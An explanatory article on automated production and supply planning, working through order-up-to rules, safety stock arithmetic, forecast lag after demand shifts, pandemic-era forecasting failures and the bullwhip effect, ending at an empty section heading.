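# How automated production and supply planning with fixed objectives fails when conditions change

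## What does an automated planning system optimise, and what does it hold fixed?

Automated production and supply planning uses software to decide what a firm makes, what it orders from suppliers and how much it keeps in stock. Supermarket chains use it to restock their shops, and factories use it to buy parts in time for assembly. The software works towards an objective, which is a quantity that someone has set it to minimise or maximise. For stock, that quantity is usually the combined cost of having too much and too little. Excess stock ties up capital, fills the warehouse and may spoil, while shortages lead to missed sales and, as Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, a loss of goodwill among customers. A large retailer could not balance these costs by hand for every item, because it may sell hundreds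 of millions of products, the figure given for Amazon in Amazon Science's *The evolution of Amazon's inventory planning system*.

### From sales record to order

The traditional design, which Maggiar and colleagues call "predict, then optimize", has two steps. One program forecasts demand, and a second turns the forecast into an order. Entrants in the VN2 Inventory Planning Challenge, a grocery-planning competition, repeated these steps week by week, and *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry.

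His loop starts from 157 weeks of sales for 599 combinations of shop and product. In about 10.6% of the weekly records the product was out of stock, so the recorded sale of zero doesn't show how much customers wanted. This unrecorded demand is called censored demand, and Szabłowski's model treats those weeks as missing. It uses the remaining weeks to forecast demand in each of the next three, because an order placed at the end of one week reaches the shop at the start of the third week after it. The loop uses the first two forecasts to estimate how much stock will be left when the delivery arrives, and the third helps set a target stock level for that week. The order is the difference between the target and the stock expected to be left.

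Lead time is the delay between placing an order and receiving the goods. Because of this delay, the program has to count goods that are still on their way. Otherwise, after one bad week, it would reorder the same missing units every week until the first delivery arrived. Planners therefore use the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus backlog (demand the firm has not yet filled). The simplest ordering rule sets a target for this position, called the order-up-to or base-stock level. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* (2026) defines each order under such a rule as the target minus the inventory position, or zero if the position is above the target.

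In a simple example, a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 20. The shop orders at the end of each week, and the goods arrive at the start of the fourth week after that. Customers wait if the shelf is empty. Each unit left over at the end of a week costs 1 to hold, and each unit a customer is still waiting for costs 4.

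The best target for this product is about 434. At the end of an ordinary week the shop has 34 units left and three earlier orders of 100 on the way, so its inventory position is 334 and it orders 100. If customers had bought 130 that week, 4 units would remain, the position would be 304, and the order would be 130. As long as the target stays the same, each order replaces what customers bought that week.

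### Why the target is 434

The target has to cover four weeks of demand, because today's order takes three weeks to arrive and the stock must then last a fourth week, until next week's order comes in. At 100 units a week, the target is 400 units. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) gives the general rule that the target covers demand over the lead time plus the review period, which is the time between one ordering decision and the next.

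A target of exactly 400 would leave the shop short about half the time, since demand over four weeks is as likely to come in above its average as below. How much to add depends on the two costs, and the argument goes one unit at a time. Suppose the shop raises its target by one. If four-week demand falls below the target, the extra unit is left over and costs 1. If demand goes above it, the unit serves someone who would otherwise have waited, and saves 4. The extra unit therefore pays for itself as long as the chance of its being left over is less than four in five. At exactly four in five, the expected cost (0.8 × 1) equals the expected saving (0.2 × 4), and the shop should stop adding. This best probability of not running out is the critical fractile:

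critical fractile = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + holding cost) = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

Song (2023), in the inventory section of *Operational Research*, traces this reasoning to Edgeworth's 1888 work on banking, which Arrow and colleagues turned into a general inventory model in 1951. Textbooks call it the newsvendor model, after a seller who must buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

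What remains is to turn a probability into units. If one week's demand is independent of the next, the variances add up, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of weeks. Over four weeks the standard deviation is 20 × √4, or 40. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, which gives:

target = 4 × 100 + 0.84 × 20 × √4 ≈ 434

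The 34 units above expected demand are the safety stock. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the conventional algorithm in its benchmark, but also caps the size of any single order.

With these costs, a target of 400 costs the shop about 80 a week on average. A target of 434 costs about 56, and doubling the safety stock raises that to about 71. Even at the best target, the shop runs out one week in five, so an empty shelf alone does not prove that anything has gone wrong.

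### The same loop for a factory's parts

A factory's demand for most of its parts follows from its own production schedule, so a firm that knows how many bicycles it will build doesn't need to forecast bicycle chains separately. Material requirements planning (MRP) software turns a production schedule into dated orders for every part. SAP, a German maker of business software, teaches MRP using a bicycle company as the example.

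Suppose customers want 100 bicycles by the end of week 10. The software looks up the bill of materials, the list of everything that goes into a bicycle, and then schedules backwards. If assembly takes one week, frames and chains must be ready by the end of week 9. If the factory needs two weeks to weld the frames, it must start by the end of week 7. If the chain supplier needs four weeks, the order for chains must go out by the end of week 5. Each frame has its own bill of materials, so the software repeats the procedure for tubes and paint.

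The software then calculates the net requirement. The factory has 30 chains in stock but keeps 10 as safety stock, so it can use 20 and is 80 short. If the purchasing rule for chains allows only lots of 50, the factory buys 100. The run ends with a purchase requisition for the chains and a planned order for the frames, and staff convert both into real orders. If the calculated start date has passed, the software can schedule forwards from today instead, but the bicycles may then be late.

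This arithmetic contains no explicit cost. SAP's *Exploring Material Requirements Planning* states its goal as having the product ready on the requested date and keeping the materials in stock for as short a time as possible. The person who set the safety stock at 10 chains settled the trade-off between holding stock and running short manually. SAP calls this basic kind of safety stock static because it does not change with the quantities required. Since each date depends on the one above it, a change to the bicycle schedule can move the dates of all the parts.

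For cheap items such as screws, SAP offers an even simpler rule that triggers an order whenever stock falls below a set level, say 500. SAP recommends this rule for parts with fairly consistent demand and a known, constant lead time.

### What the calculation takes as given

Both kinds of planning depend on four inputs that are set by people or taken from past data before the calculation begins. Some of these inputs matter much more than others.

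The cost weights are 4 for a shortage and 1 for holding stock. Holding costs are mostly visible in the accounts, but the cost of a shortage includes lost goodwill, which somebody has to guess. A wrong guess does fairly little harm here. If a shortage really costs 8, the critical fractile rises to 0.89 and the best target to 449, only 15 units higher. A shop that stays at 434 then pays about 8% more than it needs to.

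The demand model consists of the average of 100, the standard deviation of 20 and the assumption that each week's demand is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. An error in the average has a much larger effect than an error in the weights, because the formula multiplies the average by four. The algorithm in the benchmark by Baek and colleagues recomputes the average and spread as new sales come in, but it gives every past week equal weight and cannot detect a lasting change.

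Lead time and supply come from a promise or a database entry. The VN2 competition, for instance, assumed unlimited supply and stable lead times. Planners can easily underrate how much lead time matters. If deliveries in the running example take one week longer than the formula assumes, the 434 units have to cover five weeks of demand, which averages 500 units, and the shop has customers waiting at the end of more than 90% of weeks.

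The last thing the system holds fixed is whose costs it counts. The shop's objective includes its own holding and shortage costs but not the supplier's overtime when an order jumps from 100 to 130. The bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than the demand behind them, can therefore build up along a chain of firms that each keep their own costs low. Order-up-to rules do not make this inevitable. Song cites a 1960 result by Clark and Scarf that, in a chain of stages with backlogging and no fixed cost per order, such rules minimise the cost of the whole chain if each stage counts all the stock downstream of it as well as its own. But someone must then set the targets using every stage's costs, which is hard when the stages belong to different companies.

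### One empty shelf, two faults

Suppose the shop now runs out in about half of all weeks, even though 434 units should have kept that to one week in five. Two different mistakes could cause this.

In the first case, the demand figures are right but the objective is wrong, because the firm counted only the lost margin on a sale, forgot the lost goodwill, and entered a shortage cost of 1. The critical fractile drops to 0.5 and the target to 400. In the second case, the weights in the objective are correct but the model is wrong, because average demand has risen to 108 and the model still uses 100. Demand over four weeks now averages 432 while the target is still 434, so the shop again runs out nearly half the time.

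The same stockout rate can result from a wrong objective or a wrong model. With the wrong objective, the plan allowed for stockouts half the time, and they occurred at that rate. The forecasts fit the sales, so a better forecasting program would change nothing. With the wrong model, the plan allowed for stockouts in one week in five, but they happened more often because the forecasts were too low on average. Szabłowski gives this as one reason to separate the forecast from the ordering rule, since it is then clear which of the two needs work. The forecasting step also has its own objective, usually accuracy, and he warns that a gain in accuracy need not lower inventory costs.

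The wrong repair can hide the fault for a while. In the second case, a manager might raise the shortage cost until the shelves fill up. A weight of about 19 would do this by lifting the target to 466, the right number for demand of 108. But that weight overstates the cost of a shortage. Once someone corrects the forecast, the shop will carry 66 units of safety stock when it needs only 34. If demand falls back to 100, the shop will be overstocked by 32 units even though the forecast is correct.

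### Why firms use fixed rules anyway

A rule like this needs only a few multiplications per product. The same inputs always produce the same order, and an auditor can trace an order of 130 back to a target, a stock count and two costs. Szabłowski took first place in the contest by applying one simple ordering rule to all 599 series without tuning it to each, although the contest ran for only six rounds of orders, with fixed costs and unlimited supply.

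Such rules also have solid theoretical support. According to Song, an order-up-to rule is the best possible policy when the cost of an order is proportional to its size, demand is independent over time, unfilled demand is backordered and the lead time is constant. The running example meets these conditions. Even when demand changes, a system that plans only one period ahead still orders optimally if the best target never falls from one period to the next and the system plans with the new demand.

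Many shops lose the sale when a customer finds an empty shelf, which makes the exact optimum much harder to compute. Huh, Janakiraman and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Order-Up-To Policies in Lost Sales Inventory Systems*, found that the best order-up-to rule still came within 1.5% of the lowest possible cost when a lost sale cost 100 times as much as holding a unit. Bijvank, Huh and colleagues (2014), in *Robustness of Order-Up-to Policies in Lost-Sales Inventory Systems*, showed that the rule still approaches the optimum as lost sales become very expensive, even if its target comes from a backlog model with a rather rough shortage cost. The ratio in the running example is only 4, so the 1.5% figure should not be assumed to hold there. Both papers also compare the rule with the best policy for a given demand distribution, but a firm has to estimate that distribution.

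Baek and colleagues tested the formula under both steady and changing conditions. Their score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn by selling every unit demanded with nothing left over. The formula scored 0.802 on steady demand with fixed lead times. It averaged about 0.59 across all their demand patterns, including trends and sudden jumps, still with fixed lead times. When they reran the same demand with orders equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive, the score fell to 0.154.

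## What happens when demand changes and the plan does not?

The target of 434 in the running example is right only while demand averages 100 units a week. Suppose a competitor closes and customers want 150 units every week from week 1. The right target is now 634, which is four weeks of demand at 150 plus 34 units of safety stock. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores random variation for now and leaves the safety stock at 34.

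### Twenty weeks of backlog

A common way to forecast demand is to average the most recent weeks of sales. If the program averages the last 20 weeks, then at the end of week 1 the average covers 19 weeks of 100 and one of 150, so the forecast rises to 102.5 and the target to 444. Each week after that, a 150 replaces a 100 and the target rises by 10, until it reaches 634 at the end of week 20.

Meanwhile, the shop keeps receiving 100 units a week through week 4, because it placed those orders before the rise. Its 34 units of stock run out in week 1, and the backlog grows from 16 units at the end of that week to 166 at the end of week 4. The first larger order arrives at the start of week 5, and the backlog then shrinks by only 10 units a week, so some customers are still waiting at the end of week 20.

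With a 5-week average, the target rises by 40 a week and the backlog lasts 8 weeks. In the table, negative stock is backlog.

| End of week | Target (20-week average) | Stock (20-week average) | Target (5-week average) | Stock (5-week average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 434 | 34 | 434 | 34 |
| 1 | 444 | −16 | 474 | −16 |
| 4 | 474 | −166 | 594 | −166 |
| 8 | 514 | −126 | 634 | −6 |
| 9 | 524 | −116 | 634 | 34 |
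| 20 | 634 | −6 | 634 | 34 |
| 24 | 634 | 34 | 634 | 34 |

The backlog peaks at 166 in both cases because nothing the shop orders after the rise can arrive before week 5. Even a program that had the new average at the end of week 1 would leave customers waiting for four weeks. So the lead time accounts for 4 of the 20 weeks, and the slow forecast accounts for the other 16.

At a cost of 4 per waiting customer per week, the backlog costs 6,640 with the 20-week average and 2,512 with the 5-week average. It would cost 1,456 with the program that learned of the change at once. The shop's usual cost is about 56 a week, so the backlog with the 20-week average costs more than two years of normal costs combined.

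An average over the shop's entire history, like the one in the benchmark by Baek and colleagues, does far worse. If the shop had 100 weeks of sales on file before the rise and kept its safety stock at 34, its backlog would last more than nine years.

### When demand falls

Suppose instead that demand drops from 100 to 50, so that the right target is 234. The shop still receives 100 units a week until week 4, and its stock climbs from 34 to 234, nearly five weeks of sales at the new rate. With the 20-week average, the surplus takes until week 24 to clear. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* describes the underlying problem, which is that today's customers draw on stock ordered under past demand.

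A fall in demand is in one way harder to correct than a rise, because an ordering rule cannot send goods back. After a rise, a program updated immediately with the new demand could place one very large order and clear the backlog in week 5. After a fall, it could at best order nothing for four weeks, and it would still have too much stock at the end of week 7. Surplus stock costs only 1 per unit per week in this shop, but it would cost much more if the goods spoiled or went out of fashion.

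### How an empty shelf hides demand

The example so far has made the program's task easier by assuming that customers wait, so the shop knows exactly how much they wanted. If they leave instead, the shop's sales records omit the demand it couldn't meet, a problem known as censored demand.

Suppose demand rises to 150 a week as before, but customers don't wait. The shop sells all the units it has, 134 in week 1 and 100 in each of the next three weeks. Customers wanted 600 units in those four weeks, but the program records only the 434 sold. The other 166, which formed the backlog before, are now lost sales. As a result, the program's 20-week average is 101.7 instead of 110.

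Low recorded sales then lead to small orders, which limit what the shop can sell and so keep recorded sales low. After 20 weeks the average is still about 113 and the target about 485. By then the shop has lost a quarter of the sales it could have made. A shop with no safety stock would do even worse, because it would receive and sell 100 units every week and its forecast would never change.

Censored demand can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. If a delivery fails and the shelf stays empty for a week, the program records zero sales for that week. The 5-week average then drops from 100 to 80, and the target drops from 434 to 354, just when the shop needs to restock.

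The usual repair is to discard the affected weeks, as Szabłowski did in the VN2 competition. Fildes, Kolassa and Ma (2022) wrote in *Post-script*, an update to their review of retail forecasting, that retailers had to do this during the COVID-19 pandemic. Retailers had to mark as invalid the zero sales during store closures and stockouts, and the panic purchases before the stockouts.

This works when stockouts are occasional. In the example, however, the shelf empties every week after the rise, so the program would discard all the evidence of higher demand and keep forecasting 100. A sell-out still proves that demand was at least as high as sales, and some newer algorithms use that partial information.

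### Spring 2020

The pandemic revealed these weaknesses in many companies at once. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, cite a benchmark by E2open, a supply-chain software company, in which almost half of all product volume was exposed to extreme forecast error at the peak that spring.

More advanced forecasting did not fully protect against changes in demand. According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's forecasting algorithm*, the textbook methods that Amazon used in 2008 were accurate only where demand was predictable and stationary, meaning that its average, spread and pattern stayed the same. Amazon later moved to neural networks, which did much better across its catalogue, but the article describes the effect of COVID-19 on demand for stay-at-home clothing as "nearly impossible to foresee".

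The best-documented case is Instacart, an American grocery delivery service whose workers pick items from supermarket shelves that the company doesn't restock. Its model predicts whether an item will be there, and the app uses the prediction to decide what to offer and when to suggest a substitute. VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* explains that the model used inputs such as the time, the day of the week and details of the item. The model learned how these related to availability from several weeks of workers' reports of what they had found, which works only if the next few days resemble those weeks.

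When demand changed in mid-March, the metric Instacart used to evaluate its model fell from 93% to 61%, according to Vanian (2020) in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. Vanian calls this a fall in accuracy, but the metric is probably the "found rate", which is how often an item is on the shelf where it is supposed to be. Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados* gives almost the same figures for the found rate, above 90% before the pandemic and 60% in late March. A low found rate means that shelves were empty and that the app failed to hide the missing items, so it reflects both the shortage and the model's mistakes.

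Instacart's engineers made several changes:

- They trained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks.
- They updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours.
- They retuned the settings that affect its accuracy.
- They built a tool that let retailers cap how many units of an item each customer could buy.

The first change is the real-life equivalent of moving from a 20-week to a 5-week average. Instacart's machine learning director told Vanian that it meant using less data so that the data would be more recent. By June the metric was back to about 85%, and Progressive Grocer later reported a found rate above 90%. Nobody has published how much of this recovery came from the engineering and how much from supermarkets refilling their shelves.

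Instacart has since described another adjustment that doesn't require retraining. The app offers an item only if its predicted chance of being in stock is above a threshold. When conditions shift abruptly, the models show "a sluggish response" because they need many new observations, but engineers can raise the threshold immediately. Fewer customers then order out-of-stock items, but the app also hides some items that are in stock.

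The evidence on systems that place orders is thinner. *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how the change in shopping affected algorithms for inventory, advertising and fraud detection. One example is a company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India. Bulk orders broke the predictive algorithms in its automated inventory system, which had not been trained on spikes that large. Heaven gives no figure for the damage and doesn't say what the engineers changed. His source was an executive at Pactera Edge, a consultancy that the company had asked for help, so the consultancy had some interest in the story.

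*The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work during pandemics*, published by The Verge in April 2020, describes a manufacturer whose sales at a major retailer rose by 40% in March. The retailer placed a huge order for April, but the manufacturer already knew that demand had crashed and told the retailer to buy less, which it did. Joel Beal, whose analytics company Alloy worked with the manufacturer, did not name either firm but said he was seeing this "over and over". An anonymous supply chain manager at Walmart told The Verge that the company's ordering program was changing its recommendations more often and that staff were checking them more often too.

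The difficulties lasted well beyond the first shock. In September 2020, Marketplace's *Grocers are scrambling to face another pandemic panic* reported that algorithms still could not handle shopping habits that shifted with infections and lockdowns, and that grocers were relying on intuition.

All of this evidence comes from journalists, consultants and the companies themselves. Fildes and colleagues looked for published research on how COVID-19 affected forecasting at individual retailers and, as of September 2021, had found none. They suspected that the retailers' forecasters had been too busy to work with academics. The cases show that automated forecasts failed, but we can't tell from them how common the failures were or how much money they cost.

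### Is a slow rule sometimes right?

The retailer with the huge April order could be an argument for slow rules. If the surge is about to end, a system that barely reacts will do better than one that plans for it to continue.

The running example supports this only in part. Suppose demand rises to 150 for four weeks and then returns to 100, and customers wait again. The extra goods start to arrive in week 5, after the surge has ended. With the 5-week average, stock climbs to 194 at the end of week 8. With the 20-week average, it reaches only 74 but stays there until week 24, because a long average responds slowly to the end of the surge as well as to its start.

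Over 28 weeks, holding and shortage costs total about 3,530 with the 20-week average and 3,150 with the 5-week average. A shop that ignored the surge and kept its target at 434 would pay about 2,960. Ignoring a temporary surge is therefore the cheapest choice, but trying to do so with a long average costs more than using the short one.

Ignoring the surge is also risky. If the surge is temporary, the shop saves about 190 compared with using the 5-week average. If it is permanent and the target stays at 434, the shop will always have a backlog of 166 units, which costs 664 a week.

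Responding to a change in demand is riskier when the decision is expensive to reverse. During the toilet paper panic of 2020, many buyers were stocking up but didn't need more paper than before, so the surge in orders was likely to be followed by a slump. Lashinsky (2020) pointed out in *The challenge of plumbing the toilet paper pipeline* that building a new paper line costs vastly more than increasing detergent production. A manufacturer that built a line because it mistook the surge for a permanent change would be stuck with it when orders fell.

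A better reason to use long averages is that they filter out noise. If the example includes random variation again and mean demand stays at 100, a 5-week average moves the target up and down with a standard deviation of about 36 units, more than the whole safety stock. The shop's costs rise to about 77 a week, compared with 61 for the 20-week average and 56 for a shop that knows the true average. Short averages also make orders swing more, which raises the supplier's costs.

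That cost is significant, but even infrequent permanent changes can justify it. In this shop, one jump in demand from 100 to 150 every four or five years would be enough to make the 5-week average the cheaper option.

The choice is even harder when setting safety stock, because estimating how often rare shortages occur takes a lot of data. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues calculated that checking a 98% service level to within two percentage points takes 188 order cycles, or three to four years of history for the consumer goods company they studied. But forecast errors stayed similar for three or more years for only about 15% of the company's products, so for most products, a history long enough to be reliable included outdated data.

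### Why the first weeks don't settle it

When sales jump, the program first has to rule out chance. In the running example, weekly sales reach 150 by chance about once in 160 weeks, so a chain with 10,000 such products would get about 60 false alarms every week. A second week at 150 removes most of the doubt. Smaller changes take much longer to confirm, and the program would need roughly half a year of sales to distinguish a rise to 108 from chance.

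Early sales do not show whether the change will last. For the first four weeks, the permanent rise and the temporary surge both produce sales of 150 a week, so any program that uses only the sales record must place the same orders in both cases. An order due in week 5 has to go out at the end of week 1, before sales in the two cases differ. *Non-Stationary Inventory Control with Lead Times* adds that it is often difficult to tell temporary from permanent shifts even in hindsight.

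Giving more weight to recent data doesn't solve this problem. As Fernández-Palacios and colleagues note, a recent forecast error may come from a one-off distortion, while an older one may belong to a pattern that still holds. During the pandemic, promotions on staples such as olive oil produced enormous jumps in sales because people were hoarding. Fildes and colleagues, who report this example, thought it unlikely to happen again in normal times, but they expected part of the higher demand for face masks and hand sanitiser to last for years.

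Information from outside the sales record can separate the two. The manufacturer in The Verge's story knew that demand had already crashed. Fildes and colleagues suggest adding COVID case numbers, or variables that mark each phase of the pandemic, to the forecasting model so that it can treat those weeks differently later.

Knowing why demand has changed helps most when the cause is familiar and clearly temporary. Before a large winter storm in January 2026, Walmart told Fortune (2026) that it was using historical weather data to forecast shifts in demand and reroute essential supplies. The company gave no results to support this claim, but the approach makes sense for a storm, because planners have records of earlier storms and know it will pass within days. In March 2020, planners also knew the cause of the surge, but they had no data from a comparable pandemic and did not know when this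 one would end.

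## Why do orders swing more than demand?

When a shop misjudges a change in demand, the error reaches its supplier, who usually sees the shop's orders but not its sales. Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers. Babies use diapers at a steady rate, but distributors' orders to the company varied a good deal, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. Procter & Gamble called this the bullwhip effect, according to *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997).

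### How one rise in sales grows along the chain

A shop with an order-up-to target orders whatever its customers bought that week, plus any increase in the target. In the running example, demand rises from 100 to 150 and the shop uses a 5-week average. At the end of week 1 the target rises by 40, so the shop orders 190 units. Of these, 150 replace what customers bought and 40 bring the shop closer to its new target, but the supplier sees only the total.

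Suppose the supplier follows the same rule with the same lead time. Its forecast goes from 100 to 118, its four-week target rises by 72, and it orders 262 units from the factory. The factory does the same when it orders materials. The table assumes that every firm receives its full order on time.

| Weeks | Customers buy | Shop orders | Supplier orders | Factory orders materials for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
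| Before the rise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–5 | 150 | 190 | 262 | 392 |
| 6–10 | 150 | 150 | 118 | 3 |
| 11–15 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 176 |
| 16 onwards | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Customers changed their behaviour only once, and every program in the chain calculated correctly, but the factory ordered nearly four times its usual materials for five weeks and then almost nothing for another five. A factory manager who saw the supplier's orders drop from 262 to 118 could easily conclude that customers had left, although they were still buying 150 units a week.

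### Faster forecasts amplify more

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect must be when demand is independent from week to week and the shop forecasts with a moving average:

order variance ÷ demand variance ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

Here p is the number of weeks in the average and L is the lead time, counted so that it equals the number of weeks the target covers, which is 4 in the running example.

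The book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect* sets out the reasoning. Each week, a 5-week average gains a new week of sales and loses the oldest one. One extra unit sold in the new week adds 1 to the order to replace it and 4/5 to the target, so the order rises by 1.8. One extra unit in the week that drops out lowers the target, and so the order, by 0.8. Since sales in the two weeks are independent, the variance of orders is 1.8² + 0.8² = 3.88 times the variance of demand. With a 20-week average, it is 1.2² + 0.2² = 1.48 times. Weekly demand has a standard deviation of 20 units, and the shop's orders have one of about 39 with the 5-week average and 24 with the 20-week average.

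These figures are exact if the safety stock stays fixed. A program that also recalculates its safety stock from recent sales will usually amplify more, so the formula gives a lower bound. The formula assumes that a shop can return surplus stock for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this assumption made little difference. Arief (2026) used the open-source simulator *deepbullwhip* to test eight combinations of lead time and averaging period, each on 2,000 artificial demand histories. The results matched the formula to within 0.14%.

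The setting that responds faster also amplifies swings in demand more. The 5-week average cleared the shop's backlog in 8 weeks instead of 20, but it makes the variance of the shop's orders 2.6 times as large. The earlier comparison, in which one jump in demand every four or five years justified the short average, counted only the shop's costs. A supplier that pays overtime because of the swings might prefer the long average.

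The formula depends on the lead time, L, divided by the number of weeks averaged, p. If the lead time doubles, the shop has to average 40 weeks of sales instead of 20 to keep the variance of its orders at 1.48 times the variance of demand. Firms with the longest lead times therefore need the slowest forecasts to keep their orders steady, and they also take the longest to adjust when demand changes.

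A more elaborate forecast can make orders swing more. Exponential smoothing, a common method that gives the newest sales the most weight, amplifies swings in demand more than a moving average of equal accuracy. In the running example, the version that matches the 5-week average has a ratio of 5.8. Chen and colleagues also show that orders vary even more if the program estimates a trend, even when demand has none. A program that never updated its target would avoid this amplification, but it would never adjust to a lasting change in demand.

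The usual proposal is to let every firm in the chain see the shop's sales. Lee and colleagues report that IBM, HP and Apple wrote such data sharing into their contracts with resellers. Sharing helps more when firms forecast from shorter averages. If three successive firms each forecast from the orders they receive, using 5-week averages and a lead time of 4 weeks, the third firm's orders vary at least 58 times as much as customer demand. If all three forecast from the shop's sales, the figure falls to about 17. With 20-week averages, sharing lowers it only from at least 3.2 to 2.9. Sharing data stops each firm from mistaking its customer's restocking for demand, but orders still vary more than demand because every firm adjusts its own target when the forecast changes.

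### Causes besides forecasting

Lee and colleagues list forecast updating as one of four causes. The second is order batching, where a firm saves up its needs and orders less often. Full truckloads are cheaper, and fewer orders mean fewer invoices, which cost Procter & Gamble between $35 and $75 each to process at the time. If the shop in the running example ordered 400 units every fourth week instead of about 100 every week, its orders would have roughly 75 times the variance of demand, even with a perfect forecast. Batches from many customers could even out if they reached the supplier at different times. But many firms ran their MRP software once a month, often at the beginning or end, so their orders arrived together, a result planners called "MRP jitters".

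Price changes are the third cause. When a manufacturer offers a discount, distributors stock up and then stop buying until they have used up the surplus. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors involved buying ahead like this. One soup maker's shipments to distributors swung far more than retail sales of its soup, which already had a strong winter peak. The fourth cause is rationing. Buyers who expect a supplier to share out scarce stock in proportion to orders will ask for more than they need.

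All four are sensible responses to each firm's situation. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that firms should change that situation, for instance with steadier prices, smaller batches and shared sales data, rather than try to correct the people who place the orders.

### The Beer Game

An older explanation does blame the people who place the orders. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1989) tested it with the Beer Game, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week a player receives a delivery, fills the incoming order as far as stock allows, and orders from the next firm up the chain. An order takes two weeks to reach that firm, and the beer takes two more to arrive. The factory needs three weeks to brew. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of backlog costs $1. Players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what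 customers buy.

In Sterman's version, customers bought four cases a week and then eight, and nobody warned the players. Croson and Donohue, in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, calculated from his published results that the variance of orders grew by a factor of 1.77 from retailer to wholesaler, 1.96 from wholesaler to distributor and 1.60 from distributor to factory. Overall, the variance grew more than fivefold.

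Sterman also fitted an ordering rule to the decisions of each of 44 players. The median player took account of only 30% of the goods already on order. A shop that ignored goods on order altogether would reorder the same missing units every week until the first delivery arrived. In the running example, a shortage of 30 units would lead to extra orders for 120.

Players in Sterman's game had to guess future demand, so forecasting could still explain part of the result. Croson and Donohue removed that possibility in a 2002 experiment with 44 business students. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8 each week, and the experimenters wrote this on a board in front of the players. Prices were fixed, ordering in bulk saved nothing, and the factory had unlimited capacity. In theory, each player should therefore have ordered exactly the amount ordered from them. Instead, the variance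 of orders increased at 82% of the links between players. All 44 players also gave less weight to goods on order than to stock on hand.

In a second experiment, each player could see everyone's stock and backlog. Variance still increased at 69% of the links. Distributors and factories ordered more steadily than before, probably because they could anticipate their customers' needs. But 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to their own open orders.

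Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, made the game easier still. Customers bought four cases every week, and all the players knew this and passed a quiz on it before starting. They only had to keep ordering four. Even after the researchers excluded two extreme teams, the factories' largest orders averaged 215 cases. Some players said afterwards that they had built up extra stock because they did not trust their teammates to order sensibly. When the researchers announced the best rule and replaced three of the four players with programs that followed it, the remaining person ordered much more steadily, though most still undercounted the cases on the way.

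The two explanations lead to different expectations for automated planning. An order-up-to program with accurate records counts every unit on order, so it does not make the mistake that Sterman found. Croson and Donohue, crediting a reviewer, note that their results favour automated ordering. But the programs that turned a rise of 50 into an order for 392 also counted every unit on order. They amplified the rise because they updated their forecasts.

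### Do real firms amplify?

Orders often swing more than demand, though less consistently than the theory might suggest. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of goods flowing into American industries with the variance of their sales. The inflow varied more than sales in wholesale industries, but generally not in retail industries or in most manufacturing industries.

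Seasons explain much of this. A manufacturer that knows sales will peak every December can make some of the goods in autumn, so its production varies less than its sales. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, note that 61 of the 75 industries in the 2007 study amplified swings in demand after the researchers removed seasonal patterns from the data, compared with 39 before. Industry totals can also hide the effect, because one firm's high orders may coincide with another's low ones.

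Bray and Mendelson looked at 4,689 public American companies from 1974 to 2008. At about two-thirds of them, orders varied more than demand. On average, the variance of a company's orders exceeded that of its demand by 15.8% of total demand variability, and the median was 6.7%. The average was a third lower after 1994 than in the years up to then. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* linked American suppliers to their major customers between 1976 and 2009 and found a larger effect, with variability growing by 90% on average from one firm to the next.

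Both studies of individual companies use quarterly accounts, which average out shorter swings. The supplier in the running example orders 262 units a week, then 118, then 150, but averages 181 a week over a 13-week quarter. Quarterly figures would miss both the peak and the trough, so they probably understate the swings a production planner has to deal with.

Simulated chains show far more amplification. Arief modelled four stages of semiconductor production with lead times of 2, 4, 12 and 8 weeks. By the last stage, the variance of orders was on average 427 times that of demand. In a chain modelled on the Beer Game, with equal lead times of two weeks, the ratio was 10. Changing the forecasting method at the customer end made almost no difference. The ratio was 428 with a neural network and 446 with a 10-week moving average. This may be because the three firms further up still forecast from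 their last eight weeks of incoming orders.

Shortening the longest lead time helped much more. In one simulated demand history, cutting it from 12 weeks to 8 reduced the ratio from 838 to about 90, while eliminating amplification at the first stage would have reduced it only to 748. These numbers are useful for comparing remedies, but they don't measure any real supply chain. Arief's firms have unlimited capacity and follow one rule mechanically, whereas real manufacturers often smooth their production because changing it is expensive.

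Some amplification is also worth its cost. Bray and Mendelson use a cost model to show that a firm should let its orders swing when having the wrong amount of stock costs more than changing production, and keep them steady when changing production costs more.

### Correcting only part of the gap

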